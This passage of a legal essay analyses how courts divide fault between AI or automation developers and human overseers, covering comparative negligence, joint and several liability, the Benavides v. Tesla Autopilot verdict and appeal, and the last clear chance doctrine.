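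Commentators had objected that comparing negligence with strict liability was like comparing apples and oranges. The court replied that juries in other states managed it and that this jury had apparently found it easy. That is weak evidence, since a jury required to assign percentages will do so whether or not the comparison makes sense. The court's better argument was that refusing to compare would favour careless manufacturers, because a negligent manufacturer could shift most of the loss to a more negligent supermarket, while one that had taken every care but sold a defective cart could not. The comparison is also less strange for a design defect, because asking whether the developer left out a reasonable safer design is already close to asking whether it was negligent.

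In an earlier California case, which the court discussed in *Safeway*, Ford discovered a fault in some cars' brake lights and asked its dealers to recall them. A dealer and a leasing agency failed to recall one of the cars, and it crashed. Ford settled for $72,000 and then sued both firms, but it could recover nothing under the all-or-nothing rule. The judges were unhappy that firms which might have prevented the crash could pay nothing. A developer that warns hospitals about missed bleeds and a hospital that ignores the warning are in much the same position, and dividing fault by percentages lets a court hold both liable.

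Dividing fault by percentages also weakens the developer's argument that the radiologist's signature was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a student note in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that this doctrine developed when courts could not divide a loss. As late as 1932, the legal scholar Charles Carpenter wrote that there was "no human method of properly apportioning the loss". A court that can assign 45% of the fault to the radiologist has much less reason to excuse the developer entirely. But some courts still use the doctrine, so the developer's lawyers will raise it.

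### When one defendant cannot pay

Suppose the radiologist is an independent contractor with no insurance or savings. (If the radiologist were an employee, the hospital would normally have to pay the radiologist's 45% as well.) How much the patient can collect then depends on a rule that has nothing to do with anyone's fault.

Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own percentage. The patient collects $300,000 from the developer and $200,000 from the hospital, and loses the other $450,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient can collect the whole $950,000 from either of them. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment (2000)* describes the traditional version in Pennsylvania, where a victim could recover the entire judgment from one wrongdoer but could not pursue the others once paid.

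A defendant that has paid more than its share can seek *contribution* from the others. If the hospital pays the $950,000, it can recover $300,000 from the developer, but its $450,000 claim against the radiologist is worthless. The hospital is then left paying $650,000, although it bears 20% of the fault. Some courts instead divide the radiologist's share among the solvent defendants in proportion to their fault, so the developer pays $570,000 and the hospital pays $380,000. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute, would also make the patient absorb part of that share, reducing the patient's recovery to about $909,000.

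The argument for joint and several liability is that the hospital's carelessness was a but-for cause of the entire injury, and that someone has to bear the risk that the radiologist cannot pay. It seems better to put that risk on a careless hospital than on a patient who was barely careless. The argument weakens as the solvent defendant's share of fault shrinks. According to the Texas note, a developer with 1 percent of the fault could have to pay the whole award. Votruba reports a movement among states toward several liability.

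Some states compromise between the two. Since 1986, California has applied joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and several liability to pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the patient's loss were economic and $400,000 were not, the patient would collect $570,000 of the economic part and $200,000 of the rest, or $770,000 in all.

When liability is joint and several and one defendant settles before trial, the court has to decide how much credit the others get for the settlement. Suppose the radiologist has $100,000 after all and settles for it. If the credit is the amount the radiologist paid, the developer and hospital still owe $850,000, and the patient recovers the full $950,000. Because the remaining defendants have to make up the difference when a settlement is low, courts often check that the parties made it in good faith. If the credit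 is instead the radiologist's share of the fault, the developer and hospital owe only $500,000, and the patient ends up with $600,000. Under that rule, the patient will hesitate before accepting $100,000 from someone whom a jury may later hold 45% responsible.

### The empty chair

The radiologist who settles will probably not be a party at the trial. The developer can then blame someone who has no lawyer there and no reason to dispute the percentage, a tactic lawyers call the "empty chair" defence. Under several liability, the developer saves $100,000 for every ten percentage points of fault it shifts to the radiologist. Only the patient's lawyer has a strong reason to resist, and may have to defend the conduct of a radiologist whom the patient originally sued.

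Louisiana's statute requires the jury to assign a percentage of fault to everyone who contributed to the injury, including people who are not parties to the suit, cannot pay, cannot be identified, or are protected from suit by statute. That last group includes employers covered by workers' compensation, which pays injured employees fixed benefits and generally bars them from suing their employers. Suppose a warehouse worker is hurt by a robot he supervises, and the jury puts 20% of the fault on him, 50% on his employer for understaffing and 30% on the robot's maker. The worker collects 30% of the loss from the maker and must rely on workers' compensation for the rest.

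Florida's legislature overruled a court decision that had limited the defence. In *D'Amario v. Ford Motor Co.* (2001), the state's supreme court had kept the fault of the driver who caused a crash out of claims that a defect in the car made the injuries worse. According to the Florida Senate's text of the statute, the legislature complained that this led to unfair results. Jurors must now consider the driver's fault in such cases.

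The best argument for the empty chair is that a developer should not pay for a radiologist's carelessness just because the patient chose not to sue the radiologist. But the jury has to judge the absent person on evidence that others selected. In *Li*, the court also noted that a finding about an absent wrongdoer would not bind anyone in a later suit against that person. If the first jury puts 45% of the fault on the absent radiologist, the patient collects $500,000 from the other two. A second jury, after hearing the radiologist's own account of the shift, might assign the radiologist 20%. The patient would then have $700,000 from two trials and would not recover the remaining $250,000 of the award.

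### Do the percentages measure control?

Under Section 8, control affects the percentages only indirectly, because a person with few options is usually less blameworthy for failing to prevent harm. The radiologist's 45% therefore does not mean that the radiologist had 45% of the control over what happened. A radiologist with little say over the software, the workload or the time available can still get the largest share if the jury thinks that signing an unread scan was disgraceful.

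The causal half of section 8 is also difficult to turn into a number. Each failure in the scan case was necessary for the injury, and it makes little sense to call one more necessary than another. English judges speak of "causal potency", but Goudkamp and Klar argue in *The Causal Potency Criterion* that nobody has explained what this means and that the concept is empty. Strassfeld argues in *Causal Comparisons* that courts can compare causes, partly by asking which alternative to the actual events most resembles them. That gives the phrase some content, but it may also shift blame toward overseers, because a radiologist looking for one more minute is a much smaller change to those events than a company redesigning its product.

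Even if a jury could measure both culpability and causal strength, it would still have to combine them. Suppose the jurors attribute 30% of the culpability and 60% of the causal strength to the radiologist. The radiologist's share of fault is 45% if they weigh the two equally, 37.5% if culpability gets three quarters of the weight, and 52.5% if it gets one quarter. On a $1 million loss, the highest and lowest shares differ by $150,000, and section 8 contains no formula for choosing the weights.

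Votruba tested how much people vary when they assign such shares. She asked 210 people online about a driver who speeds along a wet road in fog and hits a city bus that has run out of gas and is partly blocking the way. Those who thought the driver negligent gave him 63% of the responsibility on average, but their answers ranged from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of 27 points. They also gave 15% to the road and weather and nearly 3% to luck, neither of which can be at fault. A court would not offer jurors those options, but the answers suggest that people were dividing up causes as well as blame.

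Participants who tended to explain behaviour by personality put more blame on Rick, and those who tended to explain it by circumstances put less, but these tendencies accounted for only about 6% of the variation. A juror who looks to circumstances might be more receptive to evidence about the radiologist's 400-scan shift. Votruba's participants read a few sentences and did not deliberate, and twelve jurors who do deliberate may well converge. But nothing in the experiment suggests that the figure they settled on would measure control.

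The participants also tended to choose round numbers. Only 35 of the 165 in the analysis gave Rick a share that was not a multiple of ten, and about one in six gave him exactly 50%. If juries round the same way, the choice between a 50% bar and a 51% bar affects far more victims than the one-point difference suggests.

Lawyers who study automated cars disagree about whether juries will more readily blame the manufacturer or the driver. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, predict that jurors will be especially harsh on the makers of exotic AI technology. They describe a 2017 collision in San Francisco between a motorcyclist and a self-driving General Motors car. The police report blamed only the motorcyclist, yet General Motors settled. Robertson expects jurors to recognise a driver's mistakes more readily than a machine's, because they know from experience what speeding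 or looking away from the road involves. Both predictions could be right about different cases, and neither depends on who had more control.

Appeal courts rarely correct a jury's percentages. Minnesota's supreme court says it will leave a jury's division alone unless no evidence reasonably supports it or it is plainly against the weight of the evidence. A jury that knows how its percentages will affect the award can also choose them for that effect, much as juries used to avoid strictly applying the contributory negligence bar. Louisiana's new statute requires judges to explain the 51% cutoff to jurors, so a juror who wants an injured driver to receive something knows to assign the driver 50% of the fault instead of 55%.

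## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides fault between a driver and the maker of Autopilot

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault for a crash on George McGee, a Tesla driver who had stopped watching the road, and 33% on Tesla, whose Autopilot system was steering his car. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay almost twice the victims' total compensatory damages.

### The crash and the three months before it

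Beth Bloom, the federal judge who presided over the case, set out the facts before trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee bought his Model S in early 2019, hoping it would help with a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. Autopilot, a Level 2 system, keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed while the driver watches the road.

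On April 25, 2019, McGee was using Autopilot on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with few lights, as he approached a T-junction with a stop sign. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. The car kept steering itself, but about 66 seconds before the crash, the dash displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

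McGee then dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The car's software detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, roughly 150 feet from the Tahoe, with only a visual alert. The car rammed the Tahoe into two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

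McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. He later agreed that an attentive driver could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at his speed. No one disputed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

The evidence against Tesla also covers the three months that McGee owned the car. In that time he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention, and many came less than ten minutes apart. He often cleared the lockout by pulling over briefly, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and then carried on with Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have triggered another strikeout. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not give him more training or significantly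 restrict his use of the system.

### Why McGee's admissions did not end the case

Tesla asked Bloom for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. In deciding that request, she had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour. Her June 2025 ruling was therefore about what a jury could find, and it did not establish that Autopilot was defective.

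Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash because he had overridden the speed limit and chosen to reach for the phone, and nothing had prevented him from looking up and braking. The plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Missy Cummings, conceded that drivers without Autopilot also get distracted by phones. Moore also conceded that other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and Cummings said it would be speculative to claim that McGee would have left his phone alone if Autopilot had been unavailable.

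The plaintiffs answered that Tesla could have prevented the crash. According to Moore, it could have disabled automatic steering for a week after three lockouts, or made the car brake or sound an alarm when it detected the obstacles. It could also have confined Autopilot to suitable roads. The owner's manual said automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. After an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended in 2017 that carmakers build such limits into their systems. Tesla did not respond to the recommendation. The plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system by location.

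Bloom ruled that under Florida law an injury can have several proximate causes, and a cause need not be the main one. The plaintiffs needed evidence that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injuries. She found it in the experts' opinion that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and that McGee would probably have paid more attention if Tesla had dealt with this danger. Bloom accepted that no design change could guarantee that he would have left the phone on the floor, but the plaintiffs could get to a jury without ruling out that he would have reached for it anyway. McGee's advantage in the last five seconds did not settle the question of causation either, because most of Tesla's alleged failures had happened months or years earlier.

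Tesla had a better answer to the claim about braking and alarms. It said that the collision system checked for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no car sold in 2019 could reliably have detected the side of a parked vehicle at night at that speed. To support this, its expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo. Bloom allowed evidence of the night-time tests but excluded daytime ones at 25 miles an hour because they were too unlike the crash. Even if Tesla was right about braking, that doesn't answer the claim about location, because a car that blocks Autopilot on an unsuitable road doesn't need it to recognise a parked Tahoe there.

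On the failure to warn, Tesla argued that every driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, or known to McGee. McGee knew that the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. A jury could conclude that he knew he was responsible but not how little the car would do if he failed. A radiologist who accepted responsibility for every reading might similarly argue that she didn't know which bleeds the AI tends to miss.

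Tesla's on-screen messages told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom held that a jury could find these messages inadequate because they gave instructions without mentioning injury or death. The manual mentioned both, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, failing to read a manual normally defeats a claim about a warning in it. Bloom let this claim proceed because a jury might attribute McGee's failure to read the manual to Tesla making it hard to access on the touchscreen. That is a generous reading of McGee's testimony, since he knew the manual existed and said he had never looked at it in any form.

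Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because nothing suggested that this car differed from Tesla's design, and the negligent misrepresentation claim because the two victims had not relied on anything Tesla told them. That left the jury with only strict liability claims, so it had to compare a driver's carelessness with a defective product, much as the California jury did in the shopping-cart case.

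### How a party with 33% of the fault came to owe $243 million

The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's 33% share came to $42.57 million, and McGee's 67% share, which Tesla does not have to pay, came to about $86.4 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so courts do not divide them by percentage of fault. To win them in Florida, plaintiffs must prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for compensation. Against a carmaker, they must show a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because Tesla had not restricted Autopilot by location, even though the safety board had recommended it and there was evidence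 that Tesla had the technology.

Tesla's marketing may have mattered more to the jury than its engineering. The defence law firm WSHB thinks the award shows how powerfully marketing evidence can inflame jurors, even when a driver was undisputedly negligent. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. But there was no evidence that McGee had heard any of Musk's statements about the car, and he did not believe they had affected his decision to buy it. Musk's statements are better evidence of how Tesla viewed supervision than of why McGee reached for his phone.

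The jury did not explain its percentages, so nobody can tell how much of Tesla's 33% was for the choice of roads, the weak lockouts or the warnings. Another jury could easily have chosen different figures on the same evidence, given how widely people varied in Votruba's experiment. The verdict shows that a jury can blame an overseer for most of an accident and still make the developer pay more than the accident cost the victims, though it does not bind any other court.

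According to Electrek (2026), Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial. Its share of the compensation was $42.57 million, so rejecting the offer would have saved it money if the jury had not awarded punitive damages. When human overseers usually take most of the blame, the risk of punitive damages may therefore give a developer a stronger reason to fix a design than its share of the compensation does.

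### Tesla's argument that the driver was the sole cause

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued again that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that the car was not defective. It objected that the jury had heard about Musk's statements and other crashes, and asked the court to reduce the total compensatory award to no more than $69 million, which would have made its own share about $23 million. Bloom upheld the verdict. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her saying that the evidence "more than supports" it.

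Tesla then took the case to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The fullest of the supporting briefs filed on July 9, 2026 is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other industry groups joined. Its argument on liability runs roughly as follows:

1. The plaintiffs' case depended on three missing features: limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.
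2. None of the three was customary in 2019, and ordinary buyers did not expect them.
3. Some would have had costs. A car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.
4. The plaintiffs did not say that every car needed these features, only that a car with Autopilot did.
5. Tesla could therefore have reduced its liability by leaving out driver assistance altogether, even though such systems could save many lives.

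The second point is weaker than it looks, because a feature can be a reasonable alternative design before it becomes customary, and General Motors' use of location limits is evidence that one of these features was feasible. The Chamber also said that McGee had overridden every safety feature in the car. Bloom had recorded that no one disputed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree, and that the parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. An appeals court generally resolves such disputes in favour of the jury's verdict.

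The fifth point is more serious, because a rule that penalises partial safety improvements could leave the roads more dangerous. The plaintiffs' answer depends on whether Autopilot itself makes drivers less attentive. If it does, Tesla created a risk that an ordinary car does not have, and it is reasonable to expect extra safeguards. If drivers would be just as distracted without it, the Chamber is right that Tesla is paying for a danger that exists in any car.

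The evidence on this question was mixed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety, concluded after the crash that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to ensure that drivers paid attention. Tesla recalled the affected cars in December 2023, and Cummings thought the updated software would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot on the day of the crash. But she conceded that no specific study showed that Tesla drivers looked away to reach for dropped items more often than drivers of cars without such systems.

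The plaintiffs do not deny that McGee was at fault. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told CBT News that the verdict reflected shared responsibility, and that the problem was Tesla's "reckless and unsafe deployment of its system", not autonomous vehicles in general. In opposing summary judgment, the plaintiffs had argued that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that McGee's negligence could reduce Tesla's share of liability but not remove it. That argument fits the verdict. After 23 lockouts, Tesla can hardly claim that his inattention was unforeseeable, but the plaintiffs still had to show that a better design would probably have changed what he did.

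Tesla's conduct also affected what evidence the plaintiffs could get. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. An overseer accused of inattention may need such data to show what the system detected and whether it gave a warning.

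### The dispute over punitive damages

Tesla probably has a better chance of overturning the punitive award than the finding of liability. In *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida District Court of Appeal (2025) refused to let the estate of Jeremy Banner seek punitive damages over another death involving Autopilot. It held that the estate had not shown the required level of negligence. The judges called Autopilot "state-of-the-art" and said it complied with industry and regulatory standards.

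Bloom declined to follow *Banner*. She said that appeal came at an earlier stage and that the judges apparently had no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it, or that other manufacturers had avoided it. The Chamber replied that federal courts must follow Florida's appeal courts on Florida law unless they have good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree. The Eleventh Circuit will therefore have to decide whether the additional evidence in *Benavides* distinguishes it from *Banner*.

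The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argued that punitive damages should be unavailable if a third party bears primary responsibility for the injury. But McGee's 67% measures his fault relative to Tesla's. It doesn't show that Tesla's conduct was innocent, since a driver can be extremely careless while using a product that its maker knows to be dangerous. If human overseers usually got most of the blame, the proposed rule would rarely allow punitive damages against developers, however much they knew about the overseers' lapses.

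The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the judgment or order a new trial. Failing that, they wanted it to remove the punitive award or reduce it to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. Florida law limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, but the two sides of the dispute start from different figures. According to the Chamber, Bloom used the full $129 million, which puts the limit at $387 million. The Chamber would use Tesla's $42.57 million, and it also argued that the US Constitution may allow no more than an equal amount. The main possible results are:

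| Result of the appeal | Tesla's compensatory share | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | $0 | $42.57 million |
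| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The Chamber pointed out that under Bloom's approach, a defendant with 1% of the fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. That would be hard to justify. But basing the limit on punitive damages on only the defendant's share increases the reward for blaming the overseer. With a $129 million loss, moving one percentage point of fault from Tesla to McGee saves Tesla $1.29 million in compensation. Under the Chamber's approach, it also lowers the limit on punitive damages by $3.87 million.

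The Eleventh Circuit had not decided the appeal by August 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed it as pending.

### When the driver is the victim

Marquette University Law School describes *Benavides* as the first fatal Autopilot case to reach trial with a victim outside the car. The verdict does not contradict Tesla's earlier win against the driver who had been drinking, because a jury can reject a claim if it finds no defect or if it finds that the defect did not cause the crash. Comparing the two cases also cannot show how much the victim's identity mattered, since the drivers, the crashes and the evidence all differed.

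An injured driver may be able to claim misrepresentation, which a bystander usually cannot. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in California in February 2023 when his Model S, travelling at about 70 miles an hour with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck parked across a highway. His brother, a passenger, was seriously injured. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the judge in the Mendoza case allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, based on the name "Autopilot" and Musk's public statements. Bloom had rejected a claim of negligent misrepresentation in *Benavides* because the bystanders had not relied on Tesla's statements. A driver who did rely on them could argue that the developer encouraged the inattention it now blames the driver for.

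No jury will test that argument in the Mendoza case, because Tesla settled it on confidential terms by early September 2026. In June it also settled a case over a pedestrian's death involving its Full Self-Driving system. If Tesla settles the cases it most fears losing, the remaining verdicts will make juries look more favourable to it than they are. Because the terms are secret, nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much the drivers' fault reduced Tesla's payments.

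## Last clear chance: does the final opportunity to prevent harm decide who pays?

Tesla's claim that McGee was the sole cause of the Florida crash appeals to the common intuition that whoever had the last chance to prevent an accident should pay for it. The doctrine of last clear chance resembles that intuition, but it makes the final opportunity decisive only in a narrow set of cases, and its purpose is to help careless victims.

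### From a donkey to a railway crossing

The last clear chance doctrine began in England as an exception to contributory negligence. In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), Davies had tied his donkey's front feet together and left it grazing on a public road about eight yards wide. Mann's wagon came along at what a witness called "a smartish pace", with its driver some way behind the horses, and ran the donkey over. According to Whitney's *Davies v. Mann*, a case brief for an economics class, Mann's lawyer relied on *Butterfield v. Forrester* and argued that the accident would never have happened if Davies had not left a hobbled animal on the highway. The judges let Davies keep the jury's award of 40 shillings because the driver could have avoided the donkey with ordinary care. They reasoned that otherwise a man could justify driving over someone asleep in the road.

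In 1907 the textbook writer John Salmond turned this into a general rule. A victim's carelessness was no defence if the defendant had a later opportunity to avoid the accident and knew, or ought to have known, of the danger.

Salmond's rule is hard to reconcile with the Privy Council's decision in *British Columbia Electric Railway Company, Limited v. Loach* (1915), a Canadian appeal reported in 1916. According to Casemine's *Ultimate Negligence Overriding Contributory Negligence*, Benjamin Sands failed to watch for traffic at a level crossing and was killed by a railway car that was going too fast and had a defective brake. Before Sands was in danger, the company had already impaired its own ability to stop, so it had no real last opportunity to prevent the accident. The Privy Council still held it liable for the whole loss.

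*Loach* is the old case most like a modern design claim. The railway could not excuse itself by blaming its own bad brake, so a developer should not be able to excuse itself by arguing that its software had no way of stopping the car.

But *Loach* also made the doctrine very hard to limit. Most careless defendants have a last opportunity in theory, so if that is enough, little remains of the contributory negligence bar. The High Court of Australia reviewed the results in *Alford v. Magee* (1952) and said of Salmond's rule that "the intended panacea has been almost a poison". Salmond had also lost faith in it by 1919. He thought no satisfactory doctrine could put all the liability on one of two careless people, and he preferred the maritime practice of dividing the loss.

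### What the defendant must have known

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) has a tidier version, which separates careless victims into two groups.

Section 479 covers a *helpless* victim, who can no longer escape just before the accident even by being careful. He can recover if the defendant knew of his situation and had reason to realise the danger, or if it would have found out by keeping the lookout it owed him. The Court of Appeals of Tennessee (1981) confirmed that actual knowledge is unnecessary.

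Section 480 covers an *inattentive* victim, who could still save himself by looking up. He can recover only if the defendant actually knew of his situation, had reason to realise that he was not paying attention, and then carelessly failed to act. Virginia's test in *Anderson v. Payne* is similar. The defendant must have seen the victim or learned of his presence, but it is enough that the defendant should then have realised the danger. The usual reason for this stricter treatment is that an inattentive victim stays careless right up to the impact, so if the defendant was not looking either, neither had a better chance to prevent it.

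Oddly, an overseer can be worse off under section 480 for paying attention. Suppose a woman reading her messages wanders into the path of a supervised delivery vehicle and could step clear at any moment. An overseer who saw her and assumed she would move can be liable for her entire loss, while one who was watching a film owes her nothing under that section because he never knew she was there.

Both sections also require an opportunity that existed at the time. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1979) took this to mean immediately before the harm. On that reading, Sands's family would probably have lost if the brake was too weak to stop the car. Maryland's courts require "a fresh opportunity" to avert the harm, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Civil Actions* (2026). A developer's decision to leave out a safety feature two years before the crash would hardly count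 as one. So the American doctrine mostly applies to people who were there at the time, such as overseers, rather than to people who designed the system.

### Where the doctrine survives

Last clear chance has a clear purpose only where a careless victim would otherwise get nothing. The Supreme Court of California noted in *Li* that the second *Restatement* makes the doctrine an exception to the contributory negligence bar. It therefore matters most in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, which keep the bar. WSHB note that Alabama's supreme court refused to replace the bar in 1980 and left any change to the legislature.

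The D.C. Council's *Contributory negligence limitation* relaxes the contributory negligence bar for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users in the District. Their own negligence defeats a claim only if it exceeds the combined negligence of all the defendants. The statute expressly preserves last clear chance, so a pedestrian who was mostly to blame for a collision can still try to use it. Maryland legislators proposed a similar change in January 2026, in a new version of a 2025 bill, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026).

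Most courts dropped the last clear chance doctrine when they adopted comparative negligence. *The Last Hurrah for Last Clear Chance?* (Goldman and Gilbreath, 2018) lists decisions from Texas, Illinois, Iowa and several other states. It quotes Malcolm MacIntyre, who wrote in 1940 that the doctrine was "only a disguised escape, by way of comparative fault", from the old rule that a victim who was at all negligent could recover nothing. Without that rule, the doctrine is no longer needed, and keeping it makes the outcome all-or-nothing again. A victim who is 40% at fault for a $1 million loss should collect $600,000 under comparative negligence. If the jury also hears about last clear chance, it may assign the victim no fault and award the full million.

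That can happen in Georgia, which adopted comparative fault in 2005 and still had the doctrine when Goldman and Gilbreath wrote. They defend companies for a living and wanted it abolished, but their reasoning is sound. Georgia at least limits the doctrine to defendants who actually knew of the other person's danger. In one case, a driver hit a man leaving a liquor store, where the owner had refused to sell him wine because he seemed drunk. It was dark, and nothing showed that the driver had seen him, so the appeals court ordered a new trial.

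### A bystander hurt after the overseer misses an error

Last clear chance applies between a careless victim and a defendant. It does not determine how several defendants share a loss, although people often describe it as a rule that the last careless person pays for everything.

The High Court of Australia borrowed an example from Salmond in which two careless drivers collide and a passenger in the first car is injured. The first driver's carelessness can defeat that driver's own claim against the second driver, but it is no defence to the passenger's claim. The passenger can sue either driver, regardless of which one had the later chance to brake.

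Like the passenger, the patient in the scan case did nothing wrong, so there is no contributory negligence to excuse and last clear chance does not apply. Even in Virginia, the patient can sue the radiologist, the hospital and the developer, although the radiologist acted last.

The idea that the last person able to prevent the harm must pay for it is closer to the truth when the bystander was careless. Suppose a man crosses a Baltimore street against the light, trips, and lies in the path of an automated shuttle. The overseer on board has a stop button but is looking at her phone. Because the man is helpless and she would have seen him if she had been watching, he can recover his whole loss from her under section 479 (and from her employer, if she has one). But his own negligence still bars a negligence claim against the developer, which finished its software long before he fell and had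 no later chance to help him. A product liability claim may avoid the bar in some states. If it doesn't, the overseer probably cannot recover any of what she pays from the developer, because contribution normally requires that the other party also be liable to the victim.

The last clear chance doctrine was meant to help careless victims, but in a few jurisdictions it can leave an overseer with the entire loss. Because this happens only when the victim was careless, it is a poor basis for a general rule about overseers and developers.

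### A system that detected the hazard and did nothing

Suppose the overseer is the victim: a driver in Virginia reads a text while a driver-assistance system steers. The car's sensors detect a stalled truck ahead, but the car neither brakes nor sounds an alarm, and the driver breaks his back in the crash. Because he was careless, he can recover in negligence only through last clear chance. Because he could have looked up and braked, he counts as inattentive and must show that the carmaker actually knew of his situation.

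No employee of the carmaker knew about it. His claim therefore depends on whether the machine's detection counts as the company's knowledge. Sections 479 and 480 describe a defendant who sees, realises and reacts, but their wording does not settle whether it does.

The driver can reasonably argue that what the software detected counts as the carmaker's knowledge. Courts already have to look to a company's staff and records to determine what it knew, and this carmaker built the software to recognise obstacles and decided in advance how the car would respond to them. If the tribunal in the Air Canada case was right that a company cannot treat its chatbot as a separate entity, a carmaker should not be able to treat its obstacle detector as one either. The driver must also prove that the company had reason to realise he was inattentive. If a cabin camera had recorded him looking at his lap, that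 could prove it.

The carmaker can reply that section 480 is for defendants who notice a danger and carelessly carry on, and that logging a 60% probability of an obstacle does not count as noticing one. Courts usually attribute to a company what its employees and agents know, and an AI system, which is not a legal person, is neither. The driver's argument would also penalise carmakers for fitting good equipment, since a carmaker that installed a cabin camera would "know" that drivers were inattentive, while a rival that left it out would not. But leaving out a feasible camera could itself be a design defect, which weakens this objection.

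The carmaker probably has the stronger argument that it did not actually know of the danger. It is much easier to argue that a company whose sensors registered a truck *should* have discovered the danger, but that argument works only if the victim was helpless. A driver who had fallen asleep might therefore do better than one who was reading, because a sleeping driver cannot save himself by paying attention, though it is hard to see why the law should prefer him.

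*Commissioner for Railways v. Leahy* (1904), an Australian case that the High Court discussed in *Alford*, fits the silent car better than either section of the *Restatement* does. A woman walked behind one train and onto a second track without looking, and another train hit her. She had the last opportunity to prevent the accident, because she could still have stopped when the train driver no longer could. The court nevertheless held that a jury could find for her, because the driver had not sounded his whistle, and she might have stopped if he had. An alarm in a car serves the same purpose as the whistle. If the carmaker's system had the information and gave no warning, the driver's later opportunity to prevent the harm was much weaker.

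In most states, the driver would not have to prove what anyone knew. The jury would treat the detection as evidence of how careless or defective the design was, and adjust each party's percentage of fault. That is roughly what happened in *Benavides*, where the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault even though McGee was better placed to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

### A handover seconds before impact

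If a car traveling at 65 miles an hour returns control to the driver two seconds before impact, it is about 190 feet from the obstacle. It would cover about 480 feet in the five seconds a driver takes to respond, so the driver is formally in charge when the car crashes but has no way to prevent it.

The last clear chance doctrine requires an opportunity that someone could have used. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1980) cited an Idaho case in which the doctrine did not apply because the danger became apparent only six- or seven-tenths of a second before the accident. Even two seconds is too short for someone who has to work out what the car is doing. In *Alford*, a car and a motorcycle collided within two or three seconds of the danger arising, and the High Court thought that last-opportunity reasoning would seldom suit collisions between fast-moving vehicles. A loud alarm 20 seconds before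 impact would leave enough time to act. William Widen and Philip Koopman would settle such cases with fixed rules on handovers.

Suppose the driver had been reading when he should have been watching, and was hurt in a state where contributory negligence bars recovery. He is helpless by the last two seconds, so section 479 is available, but the carmaker must also have had an opportunity to prevent the harm. It had one if the system could still apply the brakes. If the system had switched itself off, the carmaker is like the railway in *Loach*, which had lost the means of stopping through its own earlier carelessness. The carmaker would have to pay under *Loach*, but probably not under the Arizona court's reading of the *Restatement*. That reading would give carmakers a reason to have their systems disengage as early as possible before a crash, because a worse handover would strengthen their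 defence. This is a good reason to prefer *Loach*.

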